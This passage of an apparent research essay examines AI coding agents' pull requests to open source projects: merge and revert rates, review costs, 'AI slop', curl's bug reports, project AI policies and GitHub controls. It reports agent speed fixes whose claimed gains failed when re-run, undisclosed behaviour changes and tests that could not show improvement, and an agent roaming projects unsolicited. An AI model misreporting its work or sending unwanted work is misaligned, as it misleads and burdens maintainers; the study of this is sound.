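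These merge rates depend heavily on how they are calculated. Projects had merged 271 of Claude Code's 459 pull requests, or 59%. Excluding requests that were still open raises the rate to 71%, and averaging the rates for each task type gives 66%. The ranking of agents also varies. In the popular Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, the merge rate up to November 2025 was 69% for Copilot and 54% for Cursor, the reverse of their order above.

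A merge is also weak evidence that anyone read the code closely. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 90.6% of the requests, and none on 98.2% of Codex's. Someone may have read the code carefully without commenting, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

### Why projects turn requests down

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions on 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Nobody had given a reason for 67.9% of the rejections, and this was nearly as common for people's requests (62.4%) as for agents' (69.0%).

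Projects used another solution in place of 9.2% of the agents' requests and 15.6% of the human ones. Another 7.5% of the agents' requests had gone inactive, and 2.9% were experiments that nobody meant to merge. One author wrote, "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this." Eight agent requests, but no human ones, were too large to review. Maintainers cited distrust of AI-written code in rejecting only one of the 545 agent requests, though some who gave no reason may have had the same motive. One owner labeled a Claude Code request "SLOP."

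Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without a response, and these closures account for 32% of its rejections in the sample. Excluding them would raise its merge rate from 55.5% to about 65%. But a maintainer who ignores a request for a week may have decided against it without saying so, so the merge rate counting only deliberate refusals as rejections is somewhere between those two figures.

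Qi and colleagues describe a request that was closed without approval even though the change was right. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents, because they duplicated results in the text the software sends to a language model. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the deletion within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Studies that measure merge rates would count Devin's version as a failure.

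Other refusals look justified. Qi and colleagues tried to re-run 30 rejected speed improvements whose descriptions gave a measurement, and succeeded with 23. The claimed gain held up in six, held partly in four and failed in 13. One change to Cal.com made a function 25% slower and returned only half of the available time slots for one time zone. For most of these fixes, the researchers' agent had to construct the workload itself, so a claim that failed might have held under other conditions. Maintainers asked for a measurement in 3% of the 480 rejected requests in the study. Most refusals came without a reason, so it is unknown how often maintainers had checked the claim first.

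Merge decisions partly reflect the code. Merged fixes deleted more of the old code instead of adding new machinery, even when Qi and colleagues compared requests by the same agent or within the same repository. They also gave a Claude model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project, without revealing the outcomes. The model picked the merged fix 33 times, though some merged versions had probably improved during review, which would make them easier to spot. In the statistical models, a project's record of merging agent requests explained more about merge decisions than the shape of the patch did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests merged 33% of the new ones, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%.

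### What happens after the merge

In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (September 2026), Kraishan followed merged code for 90 days and looked for later commits that reverted, or undid, a change. The study covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which 4,027 came from people. The revert rate was 11.5% for human requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to call a difference.

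Kraishan also counted later commits to the file that each request had changed most. Files that Copilot changed had somewhat fewer later commits than files that people changed, and the other agents' files had about as many as people's. Per 100 changed lines, the median was 0.5 later commits for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. The difference in request size is enough to explain nearly all of this gap, because Claude Code's median request changed 495 lines and the human one changed 52.

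Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 requests for patterns that can signal a security risk, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its requests were again much larger, so they had more code that could match. A pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit any of these matches, and it misses flaws that depend on how parts of a program fit together.

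The revert figures also have weaknesses. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of commit messages, so the count misses code that was rewritten without the message calling it a revert. The search may also pick up commits that undid some other change to the same file, which might be why the human rate is so high. The comparison group is a bigger problem. The human requests come from 810 repositories where agents were also active, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent requests come from those repositories. Most of the requests behind Codex's low revert rate come from projects with no human requests in the sample. If many of those projects have a single owner who merges their own agent's work, there may be nobody else to object to it.

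Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people and compared how often the changes were later found to have introduced bugs. The agents' rate was similar or lower, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Neither study gives reason to think merged agent code from 2025 broke more often than people's code.

A merged change can last without being useful, however. Nobody reverts a speed improvement that does nothing, because it does no visible harm. Finding such cases requires running the code, which Qi and colleagues did for 30 merged fixes. They measured performance 12 times before and after each fix, at three workload sizes. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered a real gain that matched the claimed figure where there was one, and three fell short of the claimed gain. The other nine showed no significant gain or made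 the software slower.

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered the software's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. For example, a faster search in the java-util library failed to find keys that had been added in descending order, and the project had to repair it later. For 17 of the 28 fixes where the comparison was possible, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown whether the improvement was real.

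Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to run, which favours small changes whose gains vanish easily, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the general rate. They also didn't test human fixes the same way. People make inflated claims about speed too, and their merged fixes might do no better. Still, the result shows that a merge followed by 90 days without incident is no substitute for measuring whether a fix improves speed.

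### Who sent it, and who asked for it

The merge rates above mix requests from people inside a project with requests from strangers. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured the share of review comments that were on requests from an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. The share was 43% for Claude Code, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor, but only 1% for Copilot and 7% for Devin. Claude Code, Codex and most Cursor requests appear under the developer's own account, while Copilot and Devin use a bot account, so the bots' low shares are weak evidence of who asked for the work. Farrag's count also leaves out requests that drew no comments from anyone else, which are the ones insiders can merge without discussion.

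In the data that Qi and colleagues collected, operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of merges for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. They did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, almost always without writing anything. Codex's high merge rate therefore largely measures how often people accept work they requested themselves. A company selling Codex can reasonably care about that, but a volunteer maintainer can learn very little from it about the next pull request from a stranger.

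Self-merging also distorts the comparison between agents and people. In five repositories that received many requests from both, projects merged 41% of the agents' requests, nearly all of them Devin's, and 80% of the human ones. But many of the human authors could merge their own requests and did so without waiting for approval. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

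The available data on how often projects accept work from strangers' agents is poor. Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 77% of closed fixes from owners' accounts but only 6% (three out of 48) from accounts with no recorded link to the repository. That second group was mostly Copilot and Devin bots, though, and GitHub records a bot as having no link to a project until the project has merged something from it. An insider may well have requested the work. The 6% therefore mainly describes bots new to a project, and shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of unsolicited requests.

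A project's overall merge rate can rise while outsiders' pull requests are merged less often. In a hypothetical project, its own developers submit 100 agent pull requests in one year, and outsiders submit 100 unsolicited ones. The next year, the developers use agents much more, and outsiders send three times as many requests, of lower quality.

| | Requests from insiders | Merged | Requests from strangers | Merged | Overall merge rate |
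|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 30 (30%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Second year | 900 | 720 (80%) | 300 | 45 (15%) | 765 of 1,200 (64%) |

The overall rate rises by nine points because insiders now send three quarters of the requests instead of half. The strangers' rate has halved, and maintainers have to refuse 255 requests from strangers instead of 70. Even if the insiders' rate fell to 75%, the overall rate would still rise, to 60%. Someone selling agents could truthfully report that the project accepts more agent work than ever, while maintainers could rightly complain that they have never received so many bad requests.

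To separate the two, a study would have to record whether anyone at the project had asked for the change. An open issue is some evidence of that, but the matplotlib agent also picked an open issue, which the maintainers were keeping for beginners. A request from an insider is better evidence, although the insider may only be trying out a new tool. None of the large datasets directly records whether a change was wanted, so "wanted" is the least measured of the four properties, though it is probably the one maintainers care about most.

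The age of the data adds another uncertainty. Watanabe's sample ends in April 2025, Kraishan's in July and Qi's in October, and the newest model in METR's study came out in 2025. METR found that maintainers would refuse half of the patches that pass, but current agents write much better code, so that share is probably too high for them on tasks of the same size. Better code would not have got Copilot's request at GitButler accepted, because the maintainer objected to having a second cache at all.

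## The cost of reviewing what agents send

A maintainer who rejects a pull request has already spent time on it. Maintainers call submissions that waste their time "AI slop" or "extractive contributions". The terms overlap, but a submission can be extractive without being slop.

AI slop is AI-generated work of low quality and low value. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary bad code by three properties: it looks competent at first sight, it takes far less effort to make than to check, and one person can produce it in bulk. Some opponents of AI use the word for anything a model helped to make. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, rejects that usage in *ignore the slop* (2026) because he thinks "slop" implies wrong or misleading content, and most of the AI-assisted reports he now gets are accurate.

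The term "extractive contribution" comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. LLVM, a large compiler project, quotes her definition in its *AI Tool Use Policy*: a contribution is extractive when the effort of reviewing and merging it outweighs its benefit to the people who produce the software. LLVM applies the term to sending a model's output without reading it first, since the maintainers then have to do the reading. The definition doesn't mention AI or require the work to be bad. Correct code can be extractive if it is long and hard to follow and fixes a problem that bothers nobody.

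Spam is easier to deal with than slop. An advertisement posted as a pull request is not seriously disguised as a contribution, so a maintainer can close it in seconds. A beginner's first patch may be as bad as slop and take more time to review than the code is worth, but the beginner has tried to understand the problem and, with a few helpful comments, may go on to send good patches for years. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost everything because a posted change was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor. Good work that nobody asked for is extractive if it takes more of the maintainers' time than it is worth. Devin's deletion of two duplicate lines at crewAI would have been worth the few minutes needed to check it, but a well-written new feature might not be worth ten years of support.

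### Cheap to write, slow to check

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes slop as a tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource because each of them gets the full benefit of using it and bears little of the harm. Here the resource is reviewers' time. An operator whose agent sends a pull request may get a bug fixed, a line on a CV or a test of a new tool, and loses almost nothing if the maintainers reject it, but the maintainers spend time reviewing it either way.

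Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, about 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. A business that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the review, so it has a reason to filter the findings. Someone who points the same tool at an open source project can pay the $315 and leave the review to volunteers.

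### When a request is worth opening

Suppose that reviewing a pull request takes c hours, that an accepted change is worth V hours of the maintainers' time, and that a request has a probability p of being good enough to accept. Reviewing it gains pV − c hours on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/V. If a review takes one hour and a good change is worth five, a request is worth reviewing when its chance of acceptance is above 20%.

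In the hypothetical project of the previous section, that chance fell from 30% to 15% for strangers' requests.

| | Requests from strangers | Good ones | Hours spent reviewing | Hours gained | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 30 (30%) | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Second year | 300 | 45 (15%) | 300 | 225 | −75 |

Strangers send more good requests in the second year than in the first, but the project would do better to open no requests from strangers at all. Writing better code doesn't help the people who send the 45 good requests, because the maintainer decides whether to open a request before reading the code.

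If a maintainer can dismiss each of the 255 bad requests in only six minutes, the second year ends with a gain of about 155 hours instead of a loss of 75. Slop that looks competent can prevent this saving, because the reviewer may need the whole hour to find out that the code is useless.

Maintainers can also sort requests by sender. Suppose 60 of the 300 requests come from people with some history in the project, and half of those are good, while only 15 of the other 240 are. Reading only the first group gains 90 hours. Reading the second group would lose 165, so the maintainer skips it and misses 15 good changes.

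AI may also have raised the threshold. A beginner's request used to bring some chance of gaining a lasting contributor, even when the code was poor. If that chance was worth half an hour on average, the threshold in this example was 10% instead of 20%. That benefit disappears when the sender is an agent that won't come back, or a person who learns nothing from the review. V has probably fallen too, because a maintainer with an agent can often generate the same patch. If a stranger's good patch now saves two hours instead of five, the threshold rises to 50%.

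Nobody can measure these quantities well. According to LLVM's policy, the value and complexity of a change can't be weighed objectively, so maintainers have to use their judgement. A maintainer who stops reading pull requests from strangers also stops finding out how many of them are good, and can therefore keep ignoring them after the original reason for doing so is gone.

There is some evidence that acceptance has fallen. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. It compared activity from 2025 onward with a statistical estimate of what would have happened if earlier patterns had continued. Pull requests rose and merge rates fell, and the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% below the estimate. The method can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that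 changed in 2025. A lower merge rate could also mean that tired maintainers were rejecting good requests, as the calculation predicts.

### The requests maintainers flagged

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename or label such requests, so the search covered titles containing terms such as "slop" or "ai junk" and labels such as "ai-spam" or "rejected ai". It found 1,959 matches, of which 173 were removed because the terms meant something else. The remaining 1,786 came from 76 repositories.

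The earliest project dates from July 2024, and new ones appeared every month from July 2025. The monthly count rose from 13 in September to 50 in October, and reached 62 in January 2026. It peaked at 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July, when the data end.

The typical flagged request was small, with 37 changed lines in two files. Two thirds were linked to an existing issue, so addressing a known issue evidently doesn't guarantee that a project will accept the request. Most of the 1,074 accounts involved sent only one request, but one sent 52. Projects closed 98% of the requests without merging them, after a mean of 3.25 days and a median of about six hours.

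Raskin and colleagues then read the discussions to find out why maintainers had objected. Maintainers could object to a request for several reasons. The table lists some of these reasons, with a second count that leaves out the two projects with the most flagged requests.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
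| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Opposed to AI code on principle | 9 | 6 |

Only 439 requests, about a quarter of the total, were closed or marked without a reason, although the paper's summary says that most were. Over three quarters of the 439 came from the two largest projects, Hugging Face's transformers (a library for running AI models) and click (a Python library for command-line programs). Together, these projects account for 42% of all the flagged requests.

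"Looks AI to me" means that the maintainer gave no other reason. Bots gave the same reason for another 54 requests. It is a judgement about who wrote the code, not whether the code works. Maintainers pointed to an explicit trace of AI, such as a model's signature on a commit, in only seven cases, and about 14% of senders had disclosed using AI at the outset. In the remaining cases, maintainers were mostly inferring that AI had been used. Only 4% of senders protested, which suggests that gross mistakes were uncommon, though newcomers whose honest work is labelled slop may leave without protesting.

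The study shows what maintainers object to when they use the label, and that some projects get far more of this work than others. It can't show how common slop is. Many maintainers close bad requests without using any of the search terms, so 76 affected projects out of 10,000 is a minimum. The rise may partly reflect the growing popularity of the word as an insult over the same period. The six-hour median doesn't measure labour, because a request can wait six hours for a 30-second review. The merge rate of under 1% is close to circular, since maintainers generally apply the label to work they have decided to reject.

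### curl's bug bounty and what followed

curl transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars, televisions and servers, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security vulnerabilities, through the platform HackerOne. The payments attracted skilled researchers, but they also made a long shot worthwhile for anyone who could get a model to write a report.

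*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handled these reports. Three or four arrived each week, and a security team of seven maintainers had to work out whether each claim was true. This took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer. Some reports were entirely invented. One in Stenberg's slides described a crash in a function that did not exist, with a made-up debugging session as proof.

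According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. In a talk covered by LWN, a Linux and open source news site, Stenberg said he first tried a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. Three or four people did so, and after that nobody admitted it. Banned users opened new accounts. Public shaming worked a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

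curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports but kept reading them, including those from strangers. Few of these reports were valid, but missing a serious hole in software on billions of devices would be very harmful. If a review takes eight hours and catching a real vulnerability is worth 400 hours of effort, a report is worth reading when its chance of being real is above 2%.

At first, far fewer reports came in. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* mentions the drop and announces the project's return to HackerOne on 1 March, without rewards, after a month of taking reports through GitHub. Reports then surged, but they were good. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. Many of the others described a real bug.

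Ending the payments probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it doesn't explain why the remaining reports improved. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests that better tools are the cause. The surge also shows that people will send many reports without being paid.

Stenberg wrote in October that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. They often included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. But they were also hundreds of lines long, repetitive, and distinguished poorly between vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs.

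The workload grew even though the quality of reports improved. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 18 May 2026 that 18 reports had arrived within 24 hours on one Thursday that month, as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he describes working through the list almost all day, every day, and says that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. By October there were spells of about ten reports a day, according to his letter of 24 October. At four hours each, ten reports would take 40 hours, more than many security teams could work in a day, so they wouldn't have time to open every report even if each one is worth opening.

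In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that all the key maintainers felt "brought to the brink", and announces that the project will handle minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. He also complains about accurate reports that take up maintainers' time but are of little use. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options, which no real program would ever use, until something unexpected happens. curl can't ignore a real but trivial vulnerability, because CVE, the international system for numbering vulnerabilities, allows appeals, and someone else would then issue the number.

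Even work the project requests can be a burden. In late October, curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers judged five to be real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, recommending a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The project had recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers that figure somewhat. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but most fixes still took human work, and 11 bugs remained open two weeks later. Stenberg was grateful for the bug reports, but thought it reasonable to reconsider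 taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

Stenberg has no such doubts about Aisle, a security company whose AI tools have helped find 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) praises the company's accurate findings, "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Aisle's employees do much of the checking and repair themselves, and have written several dozen changes to curl.

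Code contributions haven't improved as much as security reports. Stenberg's October letter describes a steep rise over the previous month or so in AI-assisted pull requests, which vary in quality and come with long generated explanations. He suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agent produced, and curl now limits each of them to two open requests.

### Other maintainers' experience

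Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, arrow-rs and Parquet, three Apache projects for processing and storing data. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he describes a year of long pull requests from new contributors that explain the code in detail but hardly mention the problem it is supposed to solve. Some contributors send more than ten in a day. When he comments, he often gets what looks like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He would rather work with the model directly than through a "meat proxy", a person who only relays messages between him and the model.

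Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the projects needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. He now plans to favour people who use the software, previous contributors, requests approved by another contributor, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with some history elsewhere. He is changing this because longtime contributors have been waiting weeks for his reviews, though he blames part of the delay on his habit of starting too many things. This is the sorting by sender from the calculation, and Lamb admits that newcomers will need a track record to get the reviews they need to build one. He trusts that motivated people will overcome this, which is more likely for someone with a job in the field than for a student on their own.

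At the EuroPython 2026 conference, fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI for more than two hours. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that the organisers expected complaints about review time but kept hearing about lost human contact. Helping someone through a first fix keeps many maintainers going. One maintainer had pressed a suspected agent who turned out to be a person who had written the work the night before. Another redid bots' small fixes by hand to avoid giving an agent credit, which must take longer than merging them. Fifteen people at one conference are not a representative sample, but a mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues described a similar loss. The mentor said that mistakes in a patch used to reveal what its author had misunderstood, and that using a model hides those misunderstandings.

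Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of his pull requests involve AI. The early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the code hid symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the last year AI fixes have mostly been "in the right ballpark". People who once would have only complained now send a patch too. He has also met what he calls the "Promptsplainer", who pastes a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and the chatbot's answer back into the thread. He says even an occasional one can fill a maintainer with rage.

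De Icaza runs two AI reviewers, which he pays for himself, over each patch before reading it closely. They find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. If this cut the average review in the worked example from an hour to half an hour, the threshold would fall to 10%, and the second year's requests would bring a gain of 75 hours. Even a patch he can't use is useful to him, because he takes every request as proof that a real user ran into a real problem. That may well hold for a small library whose contributors build products on it. It fails for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which had no need to draw charts and had gone looking for something to fix. Lamb decided to put actual users first in an attempt to make the same assumption hold again.

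Agents have revived a project that Ben Balter had almost abandoned. His WordPress plugin for managing documents runs on more than 2,000 sites, including the UK Ministry of Justice's intranet, but he made only seven commits to it in 2023 and four in 2024. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) counts 756 commits in 2026 up to early November, 478 of them by his own agents. He says he read every change carefully and that a review takes minutes. Because he both runs the agents and maintains the plugin, he chooses tasks the plugin needs and already knows what each change is for. If his agents produce too much to check, the extra work falls on him, and he can tell them to stop.

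## What projects allow, and whether refusing agents is fair

Maintainers can't stop other people's agents, so they write rules about what they will look at. Most of these rules are new. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 92 popular GitHub repositories with a separate file for AI rules. Maintainers created eight of those files in 2025 and the other 84 in 2026.

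### What the rules forbid

Some projects refuse AI-written material whatever its quality. The programming language Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids all content from large language models (LLMs), "whether it be code or prose". It also forbids using a model to fix spelling, translate a comment or find a bug, even if the person then writes the bug report by hand. On 11 November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including stb, a set of small C libraries whose maintainers refuse even code that an AI has only reviewed.

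Projects give different reasons for such bans. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that several projects worry mainly about copyright. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, declines AI-written code because its legal status is "ill-defined". NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code is "tainted". The programming language Zig and the game engine Godot are more concerned about the effect on their contributors.

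Other projects accept AI-written work as long as a person has read it first. LLVM lets people use any tool but requires a "human in the loop". Its maintainers explained in *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* that "nuisance contributions" had increased during 2025, and that they now wanted a human author to vouch for the value of every change. LLVM also bars automated reviewers from posting comments that nobody has checked. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool that bundles JavaScript for websites, repeats LLVM's central rule almost word for word.

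The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts the cloud software OpenStack, revised its policy on 25 September 2026. It welcomes AI tools but refuses purely autonomous submissions, because there is "no accountable party to maintain the work". Release scripts and similar automation may still submit changes if a named person or team manages them.

The rust-analyzer project, which makes a tool for Rust programmers, has a narrower rule. Its maintainers permit AI help but "do not allow autonomous agents" to open pull requests or issues. The rule overlaps with LLVM's, but a person who pastes in a model's answer without reading it breaks only LLVM's.

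A few projects refuse all outside pull requests. According to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, the whiteboard software project tldraw began closing them automatically in January 2026. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, had noticed that his own AI command was posting rough draft issues. Strangers then fed these drafts to their AI tools and sent him plausible but misguided fixes. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue, a framework for building agents, closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion.

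The table shows how a project with only one of these rules would treat five submissions.

| Submission | Ban on AI-written code | Human review required | No posting by agents | No outside requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger writes a patch by hand | Considered | Considered | Considered | Refused |
| Stranger checks a model's patch, then posts it | Refused | Considered | Considered | Refused |
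| Stranger posts a model's patch unread | Refused | Refused | Considered | Refused |
| Stranger's agent posts a patch nobody has read | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Maintainer's own agent writes a patch | Refused | Considered once a person has read it | Refused if the agent posts it | Considered |

Many projects combine these rules, and some apply them only to outsiders. The search engine Meilisearch refuses AI-generated content "in external contributions", which leaves its own developers free to use AI. This policy is recent, and the earlier version that Hora and colleagues recorded only asked people to disclose AI use. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed its ban and wrote guidance for agents instead.

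### How common each rule is

Only a minority of published policies ban AI contributions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, May 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found 118 AI policies. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them, and 74% required a human in the loop. The September study with Zacchiroli covered 2,000 repositories plus 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% forbade it. Two thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it and being able to explain it.

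Hora and colleagues see no sign in these figures that projects are becoming more restrictive. But the rise from 78% to 83.3% is weak evidence of change over time, because the two studies used different methods. The second included less popular repositories and also searched projects' instruction files for coding agents, which are more common where maintainers like agents. It also counted policies that forbid AI, whereas the first counted those that discourage it.

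Projects are less tolerant of AI in conversation than in code. In the September study, 78 policies forbade AI-written comments and 39 permitted them.

Explicit rules about agents are rarer than the public debate suggests. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 measures against slop, of which only 26 were bans on autonomous agents. If each ban came from a different policy, that is 9% of the 281 policies. Many more policies implicitly exclude unsupervised agents by requiring human review. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, found 72 formal policies among its 86 or 87 organisations (the page gives both totals). Most were written on the assumption that a person was directing the tool. Matplotlib was among the few organisations that explicitly banned automated posting.

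Yang and colleagues sorted 67 projects by their main approach. Forty accepted AI-assisted work under special conditions, 14 banned it, and 13 relied on their existing quality standards for all contributions. The categories overlap, because 43% of the first group also banned some uses of AI, such as submitting unverified security reports. They looked for projects with explicit rules and followed links from one to the next, so their counts don't estimate how common each approach is.

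All of these surveys over-represent large projects. The repositories with policies in the September study had a median of 27,200 stars and 328 contributors, and the median for those that Yang and colleagues studied was about 45,300 stars. RedMonk expanded its list with suggestions from readers, including Shambaugh, which favours projects that people already talk about. Even among the 2,000 popular repositories, Hora and colleagues found a policy in only 245, or 12%. The maintainer of a small library can close an unwanted request without writing a policy, and a survey of policies would miss that refusal.

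### How projects enforce the rules

A ban on AI-written code works fully only if maintainers can recognise it. Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, believes they usually can. In a comment quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), he says that models make different mistakes from people and that users of coding agents have a "digital smell". He concedes that some AI-assisted pull requests probably got through. But maintainers rarely find out which ones did, so they can't judge from experience how good they are at spotting AI. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has argued that project documentation about AI is "for good actors", since people who send slop don't read it.

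A ban can still be useful if it discourages honest people from sending AI-written work. Some projects also address the agents directly. The contribution guide for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, has an instruction telling autonomous agents to "STOP" and remove the project from their list of targets. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it works only on agents that read the guide and follow it.

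GitHub's newer controls let projects limit contributions without having to recognise AI. In February 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, people who can already change the code (GitHub, 2026). In June, it introduced a cap on how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once and let projects restrict issues to collaborators too. According to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), an organisation can now apply one cap to all its repositories.

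GitHub's cap on open pull requests per user can be anything from 1 to 1,000, Choinière (2026) told other developers of the mapping software GRASS in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Choinière exempted nobody, so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. Requests from an AI agent count towards the limit of the person using it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Some projects had set their own limits before GitHub offered this. For example, llama.cpp has allowed new contributors only one open request since March.

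Caps restrain people who send many requests to one project but do little when many people send one request each. At most 40% of the flagged requests that Raskin and colleagues collected could have been an account's second or later request to the same project. A cap of one would have blocked fewer than that, because maintainers often closed the first request within hours, which would have left the account free to send another. GitHub also acknowledges that a cap in each repository doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects. An agent like MJ Rathbun, moving from one scientific library to the next, could stay under each project's cap.

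Other projects automatically close requests they suspect came from agents. The maintainers of vitest, a testing tool, label these "maybe automated", and they close after three days unless a real person replies. An honest newcomer can keep a request open with one comment, but an agent that answers comments convincingly can do the same.

No published study has measured whether these controls work. GitHub's evidence for caps is a set of favourable comments from maintainers, including one at the AI project AutoGPT who said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Morale matters because tired maintainers quit, but these comments don't show how much reviewing time the cap saved or how many good contributors it put off. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether any of the rules they catalogued worked. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether blocking users and restricting newcomers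 is sustainable. Projects have adopted caps at different times, so researchers could compare merge rates, review times and how many newcomers return before and after each cap was introduced.

### Projects that run their own agents

Some maintainers now prefer their own agents to strangers' agents. MacManus describes how the company Vercel uses its own agents to maintain its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. Programmers download the toolkit more than 20 million times a week, and by late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce reported bugs, write fixes and review them. A person then decides whether to merge each fix.

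After four weeks, Vercel reported that these agents wrote 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70 to 80% of issues. That is a big change for a project with such a backlog. But some closed issues may not have been fixed, and the figures don't show how many reports were duplicates or how many bugs came back. Vercel also has a commercial interest in showing that agents work well. Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro, describes a similar improvement there. Its agents investigate a report and ask the person who sent it to test a proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it.

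Vercel engineer Lars Grammel says that when a particular agent with a particular prompt has repeatedly fixed one kind of bug, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration." A stranger's agent might write the same patch, but Vercel doesn't know its instructions or its record. In effect, Vercel decides how closely to check code partly based on who, or what, wrote it.

### Judging code without regard to its author

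People who think projects should accept agents' work sometimes say "judge the code, not the coder". The nearest official version is the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*. The foundation credits the success of open source to the "merits of each technical contribution" and wants AI-generated code "treated no differently". The principle is attractive because it lets a teenager with no degree or contacts improve software that banks use. OpenInfra also holds AI-assisted work to the same standard as any other, but wants an accountable person behind it.

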